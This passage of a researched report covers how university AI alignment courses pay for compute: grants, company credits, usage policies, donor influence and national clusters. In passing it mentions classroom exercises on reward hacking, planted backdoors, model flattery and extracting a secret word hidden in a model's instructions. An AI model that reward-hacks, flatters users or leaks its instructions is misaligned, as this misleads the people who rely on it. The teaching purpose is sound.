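Small sums can also come from outside the university. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, offered grants to participants in its Technical AI Safety Project Sprint. BlueDot's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* describes the original plan, which was to give $50 to $100 for a first experiment, then up to $500 for a project with promising early results. Most applications took under 15 minutes, and BlueDot typically replied within five working days.

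By early 2026 BlueDot Impact had made 77 grants totaling over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most paid for compute and API credits, typically a few hundred dollars' worth, for people testing models, training small ones or replicating safety research. One participant received $250 for the study described in *Emergent Misalignment Research*, which fine-tuned 7B and 8B models and used four other models as judges.

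In April, Opportunities for Youth (2026) put the program's total at over 88 grants. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* now lists 1,362 grants worth $4.3 million, with a maximum of $20,000 each. The average of about $3,200 doesn't show what a student project costs, because the program now also funds living costs, travel, events and work on biosecurity. The early compute grants are more comparable, and they typically fell between Harvard's midterm and final limits.

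BlueDot's original two-stage arrangement would suit final projects. An instructor could give each group $100 at first and approve the rest once the group has a result worth extending. Harvard already required a one-page proposal and a meeting with a teaching assistant. The teaching assistant could also discuss the budget at that meeting.

### A budget for 60 students

The table prices a class of 60 students who work in 20 groups of three.

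| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Entry homework | 60 students × $40 | $2,400 |
| Midterm replication | 20 groups × $50 | $1,000 |
| Final project | 20 groups × $500 | $10,000 |
| **Total at Harvard's limits** | | **$13,400** |
| **Total at Bowie State's average** | 60 students × $50 to $60 | **$3,000 to $3,600** |

Harvard's limits come to $223 per student, about four times what Bowie State spent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the final projects. Without them, the Harvard total is $3,400, which is within Bowie State's range. Bowie State students did most of their GPU work in set labs and assignments, whereas Harvard allowed for research that might need many training runs. The Harvard total is also the most that students could claim, while the Bowie State total is actual spending.

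Spending under Harvard's limits would probably be much lower than $13,400. If 15 groups spent $100 on their final project and five spent the full $500, the projects would cost $4,000 and the whole course $7,400. That split is only a guess at what "much less" means. An instructor who promises each group $500 still has to be able to pay the full $13,400. A shared fund would be cheaper. Each group could spend $100 freely and more with the staff's approval, but the fund might run out before the most ambitious groups finish.

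The entry homework could cost more than the table shows, because applicants who don't get a place also do it. At Harvard, 274 people filled out the interest form. If all of them had done the homework and claimed $40 each, it would have cost $10,960. An instructor with that many applicants could avoid this by choosing a task that fits on a free notebook, such as emergent misalignment in a 0.5B model.

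Somebody also has to process the claims. There will be at least 100 if everyone claims, and more if group members pay separately. Universities may be able to get help with this work. In a comment on Rinberg's post, a grantmaker at the funder Coefficient Giving invited faculty and graduate students to propose similar seminars and said help with administrative costs might be available.

### Paying first and claiming later

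Reimbursement works poorly for students who can't spare the money. If a group of three uses its full $500, each student has to advance about $167, perhaps for weeks, and a student without a suitable payment card may not be able to rent a GPU at all. Some students may pick a cheaper experiment because they aren't sure of getting the money back. Harvard's low spending could partly reflect that caution. Written approval before students spend would help. In its original terms, BlueDot confirmed exactly which costs it would cover and warned applicants not to count on anything else.

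Bowie State avoided the problem by spending its own credits on machines for students to use. Stanford's CS224R, a reinforcement learning course that also isn't about alignment, emails students codes for prepaid credits at the cloud company Modal, according to Stanford's *Modal Compute Guide* (2026). BlueDot Impact now pays its grants as a lump sum and asks for a short report afterward, though it can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including India and China.

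Prepaid credits give students less of the choice that makes money attractive. A Modal code covers GPU time but not calls to Claude or GPT. An instructor could add credits for one model company's API, but a group comparing models from several companies would still have to pay for the other companies' models and claim the money back.

### Machines left running

A rented GPU costs the same whether it is idle or in use. A student who leaves an RTX 4090 running from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday pays $56 for 63 hours, about what a Bowie State student used in a semester. An H100 would cost $182 to $277 over the same weekend, and the four H200s in Wong's reward-hacking exercise would cost $1,333.

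Bowie State used scripts to shut down idle machines and capped each student's usage on every assessment. It also kept all its GPU machines in one AWS region, which made unused ones easier to monitor.

Stanford's template for Modal stops a job after an hour by default. The guide also suggests limiting how many machines run at once, because a large sweep (the same job repeated with many different settings) can use up credits quickly. With a limit of three machines, a sweep of twelve one-hour jobs still uses 12 machine hours, but it takes four hours instead of one, so the student has more time to notice a mistake and cancel the remaining jobs.

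The safest protection is a prepaid balance that doesn't refill automatically, because a mistake can't cost more than the remaining balance. A student could easily write a script that keeps retrying a failed request all night, and API bills have no such limit otherwise. In May 2026, three developers running about 100 coding agents accrued a thirty-day OpenAI bill of about $1.3 million, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). They defended the expense as deliberate, and no class would need that many agents.

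### Paying for coding agents

The budget above leaves out coding agents such as Claude Code, which write and run code on a student's instructions. Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) encouraged students to use generative AI as much as they could and told them to expect more ambitious assignments because of it. Rinberg wanted each replication to have a meaningful twist, partly so that students would have to do more than run Claude Code on existing code. In a course like that, a student without a good agent is at a disadvantage.

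Brown University's experimental course on coding agents in spring 2026 reimbursed each student $20 a month for a Claude Pro account, according to Brown University's *Syllabus and Policies*. At that rate, a class of 60 would spend $4,800 over four months, more than it would spend on GPUs at Bowie State's rate. Students still ran into usage limits, and the instructors had to cut back some of what they asked for in later assignments, according to Brown University's *For Visitors* (2026). Students in Stanford Continuing Studies' *Supervising AI Coding Agents* pay their own costs and can expect to spend $25 to $100 a month.

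Paying by use may be cheaper for a student who needs an agent only occasionally. An agent sends much of the same text to the model at every step, so input makes up most of the bill. A session of 40 steps, with 50,000 input tokens per step and 20,000 output tokens in total, costs $4.20 at Sonnet 5.5's standard price. Caching, which lets the model's provider reuse text it has already processed, lowers this to about 70 cents at the prices in *Skill Roulette* (2026), if nearly all the input stays the same. At that price, $20 pays for 28 sessions.

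Some students can get a coding agent for free. *Choosing Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), a guide for a programming course, recommends GitHub Copilot's free student plan, which includes 300 premium requests a month, and notes that Cursor offers university students a free year of its Pro plan. But Copilot's student plan no longer lets users select the strongest models themselves. Access through a university may not be free. The University of Michigan's *Codex for the Classroom* charges for the use of OpenAI's agent, and the current round of grants for it has closed.

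Grants for computing may not cover subscription fees. BlueDot's original terms generally excluded subscriptions such as Claude Pro and Cursor, which it classed as productivity tools. An instructor who expects students to use agents should budget separately for subscriptions. If everyone starts on a free plan, $1,000 set aside for students who reach its limits would pay for 50 months of Claude Pro.

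## The case for company credits and research-access programs

AI companies can also donate credits for their own services to a course. One reason to accept them is that the strongest models are proprietary. A student who wants to know whether Claude Fable 5.2 flatters its users has to go through Anthropic or a company that resells it. Other companies run training services that spare a class the work of managing GPUs. Donations let students use both kinds of service at no cost to the university, and the sums can be large. One company's standard teaching grant is worth more per student than Harvard's spending limits.

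### Tinker and its teaching grants

That grant is for Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines Lab. A student can use it to fine-tune a large model from a laptop without a GPU. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the student supplies the data, the training loop, the loss function (the formula that measures how wrong the model's output is) and, for RL, the rewards; the company runs everything else.

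In each round of fine-tuning, the student's script picks a batch of examples and sends it to Tinker, which computes the gradients and updates the LoRA matrices. In RL, the script also requests the model's answers and scores them. Students write the script as if it ran on a single processor, and Tinker spreads the work over many GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Tinker can also save the model periodically, so students can return to an earlier version if a run goes wrong.

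Tinker suits alignment teaching well because students write the scoring code that a reward-hacking model exploits, but skip the machine setup that gave Bowie State's students so much trouble. The main gap is white-box work, because Tinker's API is for training models and generating text. Students who want to read a trained model's activations can download the LoRA matrices and load them alongside the original model on a rented GPU.

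In mid-November 2026, Thinking Machines' Tinker service offered the company's own Inkling models and models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Nemotron and GPT-OSS families. Two of the Qwen models are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or chat. A class could use one to study how that training changes a model's behavior. Many of the others are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Tinker prices these by the number of parameters in use, so training GPT-OSS-20B costs slightly less per token than training the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

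About a month after launching Tinker in fall 2025, Thinking Machines Lab announced teaching grants of $250 in credits per student. According to the company's *Tinker*, the credits can support set assignments or students' own projects, and the company aims to answer applications within a week. Research grants start at $5,000.

At the prices used earlier, a $250 grant pays for about 800 short fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-8B or 60 of the modest RL exercises. The same RL exercise costs about $37 on Qwen3.8-27B, so the grant pays for six. A fine-tuning run that costs 31 cents on Qwen3-8B costs $22.40 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, the largest model on the list, so the grant pays for eleven. A class of 60 would get $15,000 in total, compared with $13,400 at Harvard's limits.

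Three courses show how instructors use the grants. In Diyi Yang's Stanford class on human-centered language models, students compare ways to train a model to match one person's writing style and habits. Aviral Kumar and Katerina Fragkiadaki planned to use Tinker for class projects in their deep RL course at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), where students train language models and models that also process images. At Duke, students in Bhuwan Dhingra's language processing course use Tinker in their final projects to practice post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Duke University's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke* and the company's announcement describe only plans, so they don't show how much students learned. None of the three is an alignment course, but the Duke projects could become alignment exercises with little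 more than a different dataset.

### What the other programs offer

Most other donations from AI companies are for research, which makes them harder to use in a course. The table covers the main programs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside the Tinker grant. The OpenAI terms come from its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and *Codex credits for Students*, and Anthropic's review schedule comes from its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* The Gemini terms come from Tech Dev Notes' *pages/gemini-for-research.txt* (2026), a June 2026 copy of Google's page. The amounts for cloud teaching credits are Google's current figures, but the 15-day wait and the $1,000 limit for PhD students date from 2024.

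| Program | Amount | Who can apply | Waiting time | Expiry | Coursework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker teaching grant | $250 per student | Instructors | About a week | Meant to last the whole course | Yes |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 | Researchers at academic institutions, research organizations and nonprofits | Quarterly review, then 4–6 weeks | 12 months | For research projects |
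| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Ask Anthropic | Researchers in AI safety and alignment | Monthly review | Ask Anthropic | For research |
| Gemini Academic Program | Not stated | Faculty, staff and PhD students | Monthly review | Google can withdraw credits | For research projects |
| Google Cloud teaching credits | Up to $50 per student and $100 per teacher | Faculty | Up to 15 business days | 12 months | Yes |
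| Google Cloud research credits | Up to $1,000 for PhD students | Faculty, postdocs and PhD students | 6–8 weeks | 365 days | For research projects |
| OpenAI Codex credits | $100 per student | University students in the US and Canada | Until verification | 12 months | Yes, but only in Codex |

OpenAI's schedule is the hardest to fit into a semester because it reviews applications in March, June, September and December. An instructor who applies in October would wait for the December review and probably get the credits between mid-January and February, after a fall course has ended. For a course that starts in September, the June review is the last safe one. A student group could apply for its own final project, since OpenAI encourages early-stage researchers, but the project would usually end before the credits arrived.

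A thousand dollars pays for a lot of black-box work. The 500-question exercise costs about $10 per student with GPT-6 Astra at September's prices, including the grading, so a class of 60 would spend $615, or about $80 with GPT-6 Luna. The harder part for the instructor is convincingly describing a course as a research project. One honest way to do this is to have the whole class work on a single study, with each student testing a different behavior.

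Anthropic reviews applications for credits on the first Monday of each month, so instructors can plan around that date. But it receives thousands of applications a month and limits the credits to safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority. Recipients can use only Anthropic's standard models, not experimental or unreleased ones. An instructor should ask how large the credits are and when they expire before writing assignments that depend on them.

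The largest donations go to scientists. Anthropic offers up to $50,000 in credits per project through a program focused on biology and the life sciences (*Expanding support for scientists*). It also gives research groups free standard seats on a Claude team plan, but a principal investigator has to sign up and add lab members (*Claude Team plan for scientists*, 2026). OpenAI's program for 100,000 researchers gives free access to ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 users at a limited number of universities (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists*, 2026). An instructor who also runs a lab might benefit from these offers, but most of the class wouldn't.

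Credits for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go directly to students. The credits help with the agent costs described earlier but don't pay for API calls to the models a class wants to test.

### Cloud credits for teaching

Google Cloud's teaching credits are smaller than the Tinker grant but much more flexible, since a student can use them to rent a GPU for white-box work. Google gives them to faculty at eligible nonprofit institutions. The $50 credit is close to the average that Bowie State's students spent in a semester.

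Once Google approves a course, the instructor forwards a link to the students. Each student confirms a school email address, receives a coupon code and redeems it in a Google account, according to Google's *Get and redeem education credits*. Students don't need a credit card, which removes one of the main drawbacks of reimbursement. Groups can pool their coupons, so three students can put $150 into one project.

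*Get and redeem education credits* says that Google's credits expire a year after students redeem them, but in 2024 Google counted the 12 months from the start of the course and gave students 16 weeks to redeem their coupons. The dates in *Google Cloud credits*, from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, fit the second rule. Students in a 2025–26 course could redeem coupons until 8 January 2026 and spend the credit until 8 September, so a student who waited until the last day to redeem had about four months less to spend it. The instructors advised students to develop on their own computers and save the credit for the second half of the project.

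NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs discussed in this report, provides teaching kits with slides, notebooks and cloud credits for labs. Instructors who join the program also get codes for online courses, worth up to $90 per student. Each course includes a GPU that students use through a browser. The generative AI kit covers language models and efficient fine-tuning, so it could prepare students for alignment exercises, though it wouldn't replace them.

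Any of these offers can close. By April 2026, the cloud company Nebius was no longer taking applications for its research credits program for faculty, PhD students and other postgraduates. Google has also closed its free Colab Pro offer to new students.

### When an exercise needs a proprietary model

Students can do most alignment exercises with an open-weight model, including writing test questions, planting a backdoor and measuring reward hacking. They need a proprietary model when they are studying that model itself, as a Harvard group did when it checked whether commercial models invent case law. They may also need one for long tasks with coding agents, because a weak model fails too early to do anything interesting.

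Some of the topics listed by OpenAI's program are hard to study through a commercial API, because these APIs don't expose activations. Those topics include how models work "mechanistically" and how to extract knowledge hidden inside them. A student interested in those questions would learn more from running OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models on a rented GPU.

Many APIs also withhold token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a student asks a yes-or-no question twice, adding a hint the second time about what the user believes, and the hint raises the model's probability of answering "yes" from 55 to 70 percent. If the API returns token probabilities, the student can see the change in two calls. Otherwise, the student has to ask each version many times and count the replies, because "yes" is the most likely answer to both. After 100 repetitions, the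 standard error of an estimate near 50 percent is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points.

The repetitions can become expensive. Asking 500 questions 100 times each takes 50,000 calls. With 300 tokens per question and a one-token reply, those calls cost about $1.53 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $122 on Fable 5.2. The student then has to repeat all the calls with the hint added.

Features also change without much notice. In October 2025, Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* listed token probabilities and fine-tuning among the ways to study Gemini, but the June 2026 version lists neither. The API may still support both, so an instructor should send a test request before building an assignment on either one.

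### Usage policies and suspended accounts

Alignment assignments often ask students to make a model misbehave, which can look like abuse to the company running it. OpenAI invites proposals on red teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. But its usage policies still apply to researchers with donated credits, and those who think OpenAI suspended them by mistake have to appeal through its help center. If the appeal takes two weeks, a student could miss the deadline.

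A shared account makes this worse. If 60 students use the instructor's credits through one account, a few harmful prompts from one of them could cut off the whole class. Separate accounts limit the damage, though OpenAI issues research credits to the account named in the application and doesn't transfer them.

Instructors can avoid most of the risk by choosing a harmless target for assignments. For example, they can put a secret word in the model's instructions and have students try to extract it. The students practice the same kinds of attack people use to get dangerous information, but don't have to ask for any. A class that needs to study harmful requests can run an open-weight model on its own GPU, where no company can suspend its account for the prompts, though the university's rules still apply.

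Coursework that uses proprietary models probably can't include biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can hinder legitimate researchers, but it gives less restricted access only to vetted institutions that have service agreements with the company.

Account checks can exclude students too. A researcher on OpenAI's free tier must add a valid payment method before asking for higher rate limits, and OpenAI places a temporary $5 hold on the card. Instructors can find this out in advance by testing the assignment on a newly created account instead of one they have used for years.

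### Models that disappear before next year

An assignment that worked last fall may fail this fall because the provider has retired the model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized versions and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance problems can shorten any of these periods. Six months' notice covers a semester but not the year between offerings of a course.

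A company's schedule for retiring models and tools can also disrupt a semester. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down the original GPT-5 and o3 models on 11 December, around the time many fall final projects are due. Its Evals platform, which ran tests on models, was due to close on 30 November. OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027, though their existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

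Tinker's lineup changes even faster. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Lineup* listed 22 models in April 2026, and by mid-July the company had retired 18 of them. Its *Model Deprecations* recommends a replacement for each retired model and advises users to "avoid building hard dependencies on any specific model."

Replacement models keep the code running but can ruin the experiment. The page recommends Qwen3.5-9B-Base in place of the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. A class that used those three to see how an effect changes with model size would then have only one model. Even when an assignment still works, students can't easily compare their results with last year's, because a difference could come from their method or from the new model.

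Open-weight models avoid this if the instructor keeps a copy of the parameters. For proprietary models, an instructor can at best save every prompt and reply from each year. Later students can then grade the old replies and compare them with new ones, though they can't ask the old model anything else.

### How donors can shape a course

Critics of company donations worry about donors' influence on courses as well as disappearing models. The simplest form of influence is the choice of platform. Students who spend a semester with one company's models learn its tools and may keep using them at work. A class with credits for one API is also likely to study that company's models, even when comparing models from different companies would be more useful.

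Companies have a commercial interest in providing credits and research access. Anthropic's *Supporting student builders* offers undergraduates a $3,600 stipend to lead a Claude Builder Club, with API credits for members and workshops with guest speakers from Anthropic. The clubs are separate from courses, but Anthropic has the same commercial reason to support both, because students who like Claude may become customers.

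Expiring credits can also distort a course, because a group with $200 in credits that expire at the end of the month has a reason to run whatever experiment uses them up. When reviewing a new application, Google may consider how much credit an instructor's earlier classes used, which gives the instructor a similar reason to encourage spending.

The most serious worry is a conflict of interest, because alignment students look for faults in models and the donor may own the model they are criticizing. Nothing suggests that Barak's job at OpenAI softened anyone's conclusions at Harvard. But an instructor who needs the grant renewed might hesitate to set an assignment that embarrasses the company, and nobody outside the course would notice if the instructor left it out.

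Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) reviewed the voluntary access programs of several AI developers and described their approach as "varied and often insufficient" for public-interest research. Because developers decide who gets access, they can favor work that matches their own priorities or threatens their business less. Mozilla also warned that their selection processes may lack staff and transparency.

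Current terms partly fit that description. Anthropic funds topics that it considers high priority, and OpenAI checks whether proposals fit its research priorities. Still, those priorities include misuse and robustness, so OpenAI is inviting people to find faults in its own products. Mozilla's review shows that companies can steer research, but it doesn't measure how often they do, and it covers researchers' access to models rather than teaching. To measure the effect on courses, someone would have to compare assignments before and after a grant, ideally with similar courses that received none.

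Under Google's *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs*, recipients declare that the credits won't harm Google's current or future ability to do business with their institution. This term is most likely there because purchasing rules can bar a supplier who has given gifts. It doesn't forbid criticism of Google, but a professor at a public university should check the local rules before accepting the credits.

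### Keeping a course independent of its donors

Instructors can accept the money and still reduce these problems, first by keeping their code portable. If every assignment calls models through one short function, with the model's name in a settings file, changing providers takes minutes. Tinker's text generation already works with code written for OpenAI's API, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*. Training code is harder to move, but Tinker has at least one alternative. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* also has users write the training loop while the company runs the machines.

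Portability also depends on access to the weights. When Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026, it withheld the weights until outside safety testing was complete, and users couldn't download their trained checkpoints. The company promised to make both available the following week (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). A short delay like that is reasonable, but a class shouldn't start a project on such a model until the weights are out.

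Credits from several donors make models easier to compare and reduce any one company's influence on the course, but they also mean more applications, accounts and expiry dates to manage. Two donors are probably enough for most courses, such as Tinker for training and one API provider for black-box tests, with a small cash budget for calls to other companies' models.

Disclosure takes very little effort. In the syllabus, the instructor can name each donor, the amount, any conditions and their own ties to the company, and promise that grades won't depend on whether results flatter the donor. For larger projects, an instructor could ask for terms like those in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*. Anthropic gave three outside groups access to an analysis of about 250,000 conversations and kept the right to review their work only for user privacy, information that could help people break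 its policies, confidential information and accuracy. Under such terms, a company could still dispute an unwelcome finding on grounds of accuracy.

The last precaution is to prepare a version of each assignment that works without credits. Free notebooks are enough for many assignments, and some laptops can now run fairly strong models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 26.4 billion parameters that needs about 20 GB of memory. The company's researchers ran it offline on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB. Few students own a computer like that, but a department could keep one for the class to share.

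The core exercises also cost little compared with the grants. Ten short fine-tuning runs and two modest RL exercises on Qwen3-8B cost $11.38 per student on Tinker, or $683 for a class of 60. If the university can guarantee that amount, losing a $15,000 grant would shrink the final projects but wouldn't stop the course.

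## The case for university clusters and national computers

A university that owns its GPUs doesn't need a company's permission to teach with them, and no donor can withdraw them mid-semester. Supporters also argue that owning is cheaper, because hundreds of people can share one machine and keep it in use day and night. If a university has too few GPUs, its instructors can apply for an allocation on a national computer, which a government pays for and many universities share.

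The savings depend on how busy the machine is. Access to national computers is also less steady than supporters suggest, partly because companies donate some of the resources.

### How a class uses a cluster

A cluster is a group of computers, or nodes, on one network. Before the course starts, the instructor sends the computing center a list of students, and the center creates their accounts. Students log in to a shared node and prepare their work there. To use GPUs on another node, they submit a job, which is a short script that specifies what program to run, how many GPUs it needs, and for how long. A scheduler, often Slurm, queues the job and starts it when suitable GPUs are free.

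Queues cause trouble near a deadline. If 60 students submit one-hour jobs to eight GPUs at once, the last four jobs start seven hours later. With 15-minute jobs, the longest wait is an hour and 45 minutes. Both figures assume that nobody else is using those GPUs, so a class usually needs a reservation, which keeps certain GPUs free for the class at certain hours.

Many centers also let students open a notebook in a browser. The scheduler runs the notebook as a job, so the student holds the GPU for the whole session, even while thinking. This suits a supervised lab with enough GPUs for everyone. For homework, ordinary jobs are more efficient because each GPU goes to the next student as soon as a student's program ends.

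Shared storage also saves disk space, because a whole class can read the same copy of a model. Llama 3.1 8B takes up 16 GB at 16-bit precision, so 60 separate copies would need 960 GB.

The University of Utah's computing center supports 20 to 25 classes a semester, according to *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026). The center reserves GPUs for these classes and sets up notebooks with the software each one needs. Users can also run jobs as guests on about 400 GPUs in "owner" nodes, which research groups bought. On many clusters, an owner's job can interrupt a guest's, so students who use such nodes should save checkpoints.

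Utah is also adding a supercomputer with 33 nodes, each with eight H200s. One node has 1,128 GB of GPU memory, enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. Renting eight H200s from Runpod would cost $42.32 an hour. In June the center expected the machine to be fully operational in fall 2026 and planned to open it to educators as well as researchers.

Access is less uniform in Germany, where *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 academic clusters. TU Darmstadt, RWTH Aachen, TU Dresden and the University of Mainz open limited parts of their research clusters to teaching. Of the 87 clusters, ten serve only specific research groups, twelve generally require a peer-reviewed proposal, and nine require only a simple request. An instructor should ask about access rules before designing assignments around a campus cluster.

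### One model for the whole class

Students can share a GPU to query a model. At Charles University in Prague, staff ran four models on the university's cluster, each on one GPU, and gave the whole class access through an API. *Teaching LLMs at Charles University* (Helcl, Kasner and colleagues, 2024) reports that 51 students enrolled and around 30 took an active part. Working in teams of up to five, they had the models write weather reports from raw data and translate text from 21 languages. They could change the prompts and the settings that control how a model picks each token.

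One of the two assignments included both Mistral 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct, so an alignment class could use the same setup to compare a base model with its instruction-trained version.

The four GPUs were a small part of the cluster. Helcl and colleagues expected the arrangement to work for a few hundred active students and thought the course would run short of teaching assistants first. They hadn't tested this, but it is plausible for short questions and answers because a GPU can process many students' prompts together. The estimate wouldn't hold for RL, and students can't do white-box work through a text API.

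Instructors can get a similar service without running it themselves. The National Research Platform, a network of shared academic machines in the US, hosts open-weight models that researchers and classes can use through an API or a chat page. According to the platform's *NRP-Managed LLMs*, users must belong to a group with permission to use the models. They then create an access key and can run code written for OpenAI's API by pointing it to a different web address. This makes the platform a useful backup if credits from a company run out.

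The platform has offered Gemma 3 27B and a 235B Qwen3 model stored at 8 bits. The Qwen model needs 235 GB of memory for its parameters alone, far more than a single H200 has, so free access to it is valuable to a class. But the platform retires models, and those it is still evaluating can change without notice. Instructors should choose a model marked as generally supported.

### When owning costs less than renting

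Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight 80 GB A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy in 2024, while reserving an equivalent from AWS for five years cost about $650,000. If all eight GPUs are in use for all five years, that comes to at most 57 cents per GPU hour for the owned machine and about $1.86 for the reserved one.

No cluster is that busy, though, and a class can rent by the hour instead of reserving a machine for years. At Runpod's December price of $2.09, $200,000 pays for about 95,700 GPU hours, or 27 percent of the machine's capacity over five years. Buying is cheaper only if people use more of the capacity than that. At the 75 cents an hour that McCormick found for an A100 on Colab in March, the break-even point rises to 76 percent. Electricity and staff raise both break-even points, since the purchase price covers only hardware.

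One course uses far too few GPU hours to justify buying the machine. If 60 students each use 45 GPU hours, as the heavier users at Bowie State typically did, they need 2,700 hours a semester, or 27,000 over five years with two semesters a year. That is under 8 percent of the machine's capacity, and renting the same hours from Runpod would cost about $56,000. At Runpod's price, it would take four such courses every semester to justify the purchase. The argument for owning therefore depends on researchers using the GPUs between classes, as they do at Utah.

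Classes also need most of their computing in short bursts before deadlines. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) recommends considering the cloud for work that needs large resources for a short time. But cloud prices vary by provider. In September 2026, specialist companies charged about $2 to $3.50 an hour for an H100, while Azure and AWS charged around $7 to $11, according to *AquiLLM* (2026). Owning hardware therefore pays off much sooner at a university whose purchasing rules allow only the large providers.

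The cheapest cluster is made from computers a college already has. Herald College Kathmandu in Nepal linked four machines of the kind found in computer labs, each with a 4 GB GTX 1650 GPU. *Cost-Effective Deep Learning Infrastructure with NVIDIA GPU* (Ghimire, Giri and colleagues, 2025) reports an electricity cost of 5,760 Nepalese rupees a month, compared with 29,640 for renting a 16 GB T4 for similar use.

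That comparison leaves out the computers and the work of running them. It also treats four 4 GB cards as equivalent to one 16 GB card, though the cards can't work as a single GPU and one of the four machines only manages the others. A student gets 4 GB, which is enough to read activations in a 1B model but not a 3B one. A free Colab T4 can do more when one is available. The college's cluster is most useful where the internet connection is unreliable or students need GPU access that Google can't cut off.

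Putting the cluster online also created security work. The administrator's account received roughly 2,000 to 6,000 failed login attempts a day, probably from bots. The team blocked remote logins to that account and installed software that bans an address for an hour after six wrong passwords. A department that builds its own cluster needs someone to do ongoing maintenance like this.

### How satisfied researchers are with local machines

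Many academics have no alternative to their university's GPUs. In the April 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their clusters 3 out of 5 or lower. One said waits for GPUs could last two to three days, and another said they were much longer around deadlines.

The survey covered 50 researchers at 35 institutions in several countries, about 60 percent of them PhD students. It spread by word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people frustrated by a lack of GPUs may have been more likely to answer. Newer figures are hard to find, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) still relied on the same survey.

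Researchers who are dissatisfied with their computing power may still have enough for teaching. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, whereas most exercises described earlier need one GPU for a few hours. One professor's liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, but that machine could run four copies of an 8B model for white-box work, with groups taking turns. The long waits are a more serious problem for a course, so a reservation matters more than the total number of GPUs on campus.

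Computing resources can differ greatly between universities. Khandelwal and colleagues note that Switzerland planned 10,000 H100s for its universities, and *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found GPUs concentrated at a few institutions. National programs try to reduce such gaps by giving people at other institutions time on large machines.

### Applying to the NAIRR pilot

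The main US program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in January 2024 with other federal agencies, companies and nonprofits. It gives researchers and educators access to GPUs, datasets, software and hosted models. Its Classroom track supports undergraduate and graduate courses that involve AI, as well as short training programs. All instructors and students must be physically in the US, which rules out remote students who are abroad.

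*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that an application takes under three pages. The instructor describes the course, calculates how much computing it needs, and states what support the students will require and who will teach them. At least two reviewers read each proposal. A committee with members from every resource provider then matches successful proposals to machines or services, and may change the amount of computing or offer a different resource.

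Reviews happen about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th. Applicants hear back within three months, and setup takes another one to three weeks. The table shows the slowest case for a fall course that starts on 1 September, counting the three months from the deadline.

| Deadline | Latest notice | Latest end of setup | Effect on the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 15 July | 5 August | Ready almost four weeks early |
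| 15 May | 15 August | 5 September | Ready in the first week |
| 15 June | 15 September | 6 October | Five weeks late |
| 15 September | 15 December | 5 January | Too late for fall, but in time for most spring courses |

Many applicants probably hear sooner, but an instructor who applies in June should have free notebooks or rented GPUs ready for the first month. Applying in April is safer because it also leaves time to reapply. Allocations must be used within 12 months, so one that starts in August can cover fall and spring but not the following fall.

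Reviewers expect the request to be based on tests run on the same or similar machines. An instructor can run these tests through the pilot's Start-Up track, which gives access to one resource for up to three months. Reviewers decide on Start-Up applications within two weeks, so an instructor could apply in February, run every assignment in March, and use the measured hours in the Classroom application in April.

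Dahan and colleagues include a sample request for a class of 150. Each student uses a notebook without a GPU for six hours a week over 18 weeks. For the final project, each also gets at least half an A100 for ten hours a week over two weeks, for a class total of 3,000 GPU hours. Jetstream2, a national research cloud, charges 32 service units an hour for that much of a GPU, so the request is for 96,000 units. Renting whole A100s from Runpod for 3,000 hours would cost $6,270 to $6,570.

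An alignment course could use the same method. Sixty students with 45 hours each on half an A100 would need 86,400 units. If the exercises required a full H100, which costs 128 units an hour on Jetstream2 according to *AquiLLM*, the total would be 345,600. Instructors may want to check whether an assignment needs the larger GPU before asking for it.

AI alignment should fit the pilot well, since its research priorities include interpretability, security and trust in AI. Atkins and colleagues list a Utah project on detecting misalignment among those with allocations. However, reviewers judge classroom applications by different criteria, mainly the educational value, the instructor's preparation and whether the request matches the available machines.

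NAIRR doesn't supply a help desk for students. The instructor, a teaching assistant or someone else at the university has to be the main source of technical support, and reviewers check that the institution will provide it. The National Research Platform's classroom service reduces this work. It offers browser-based notebooks with GPUs and common software already set up, and instructors can request it through NAIRR Classroom, according to ACCESS's *AI EDU RCN Webinar Series*.

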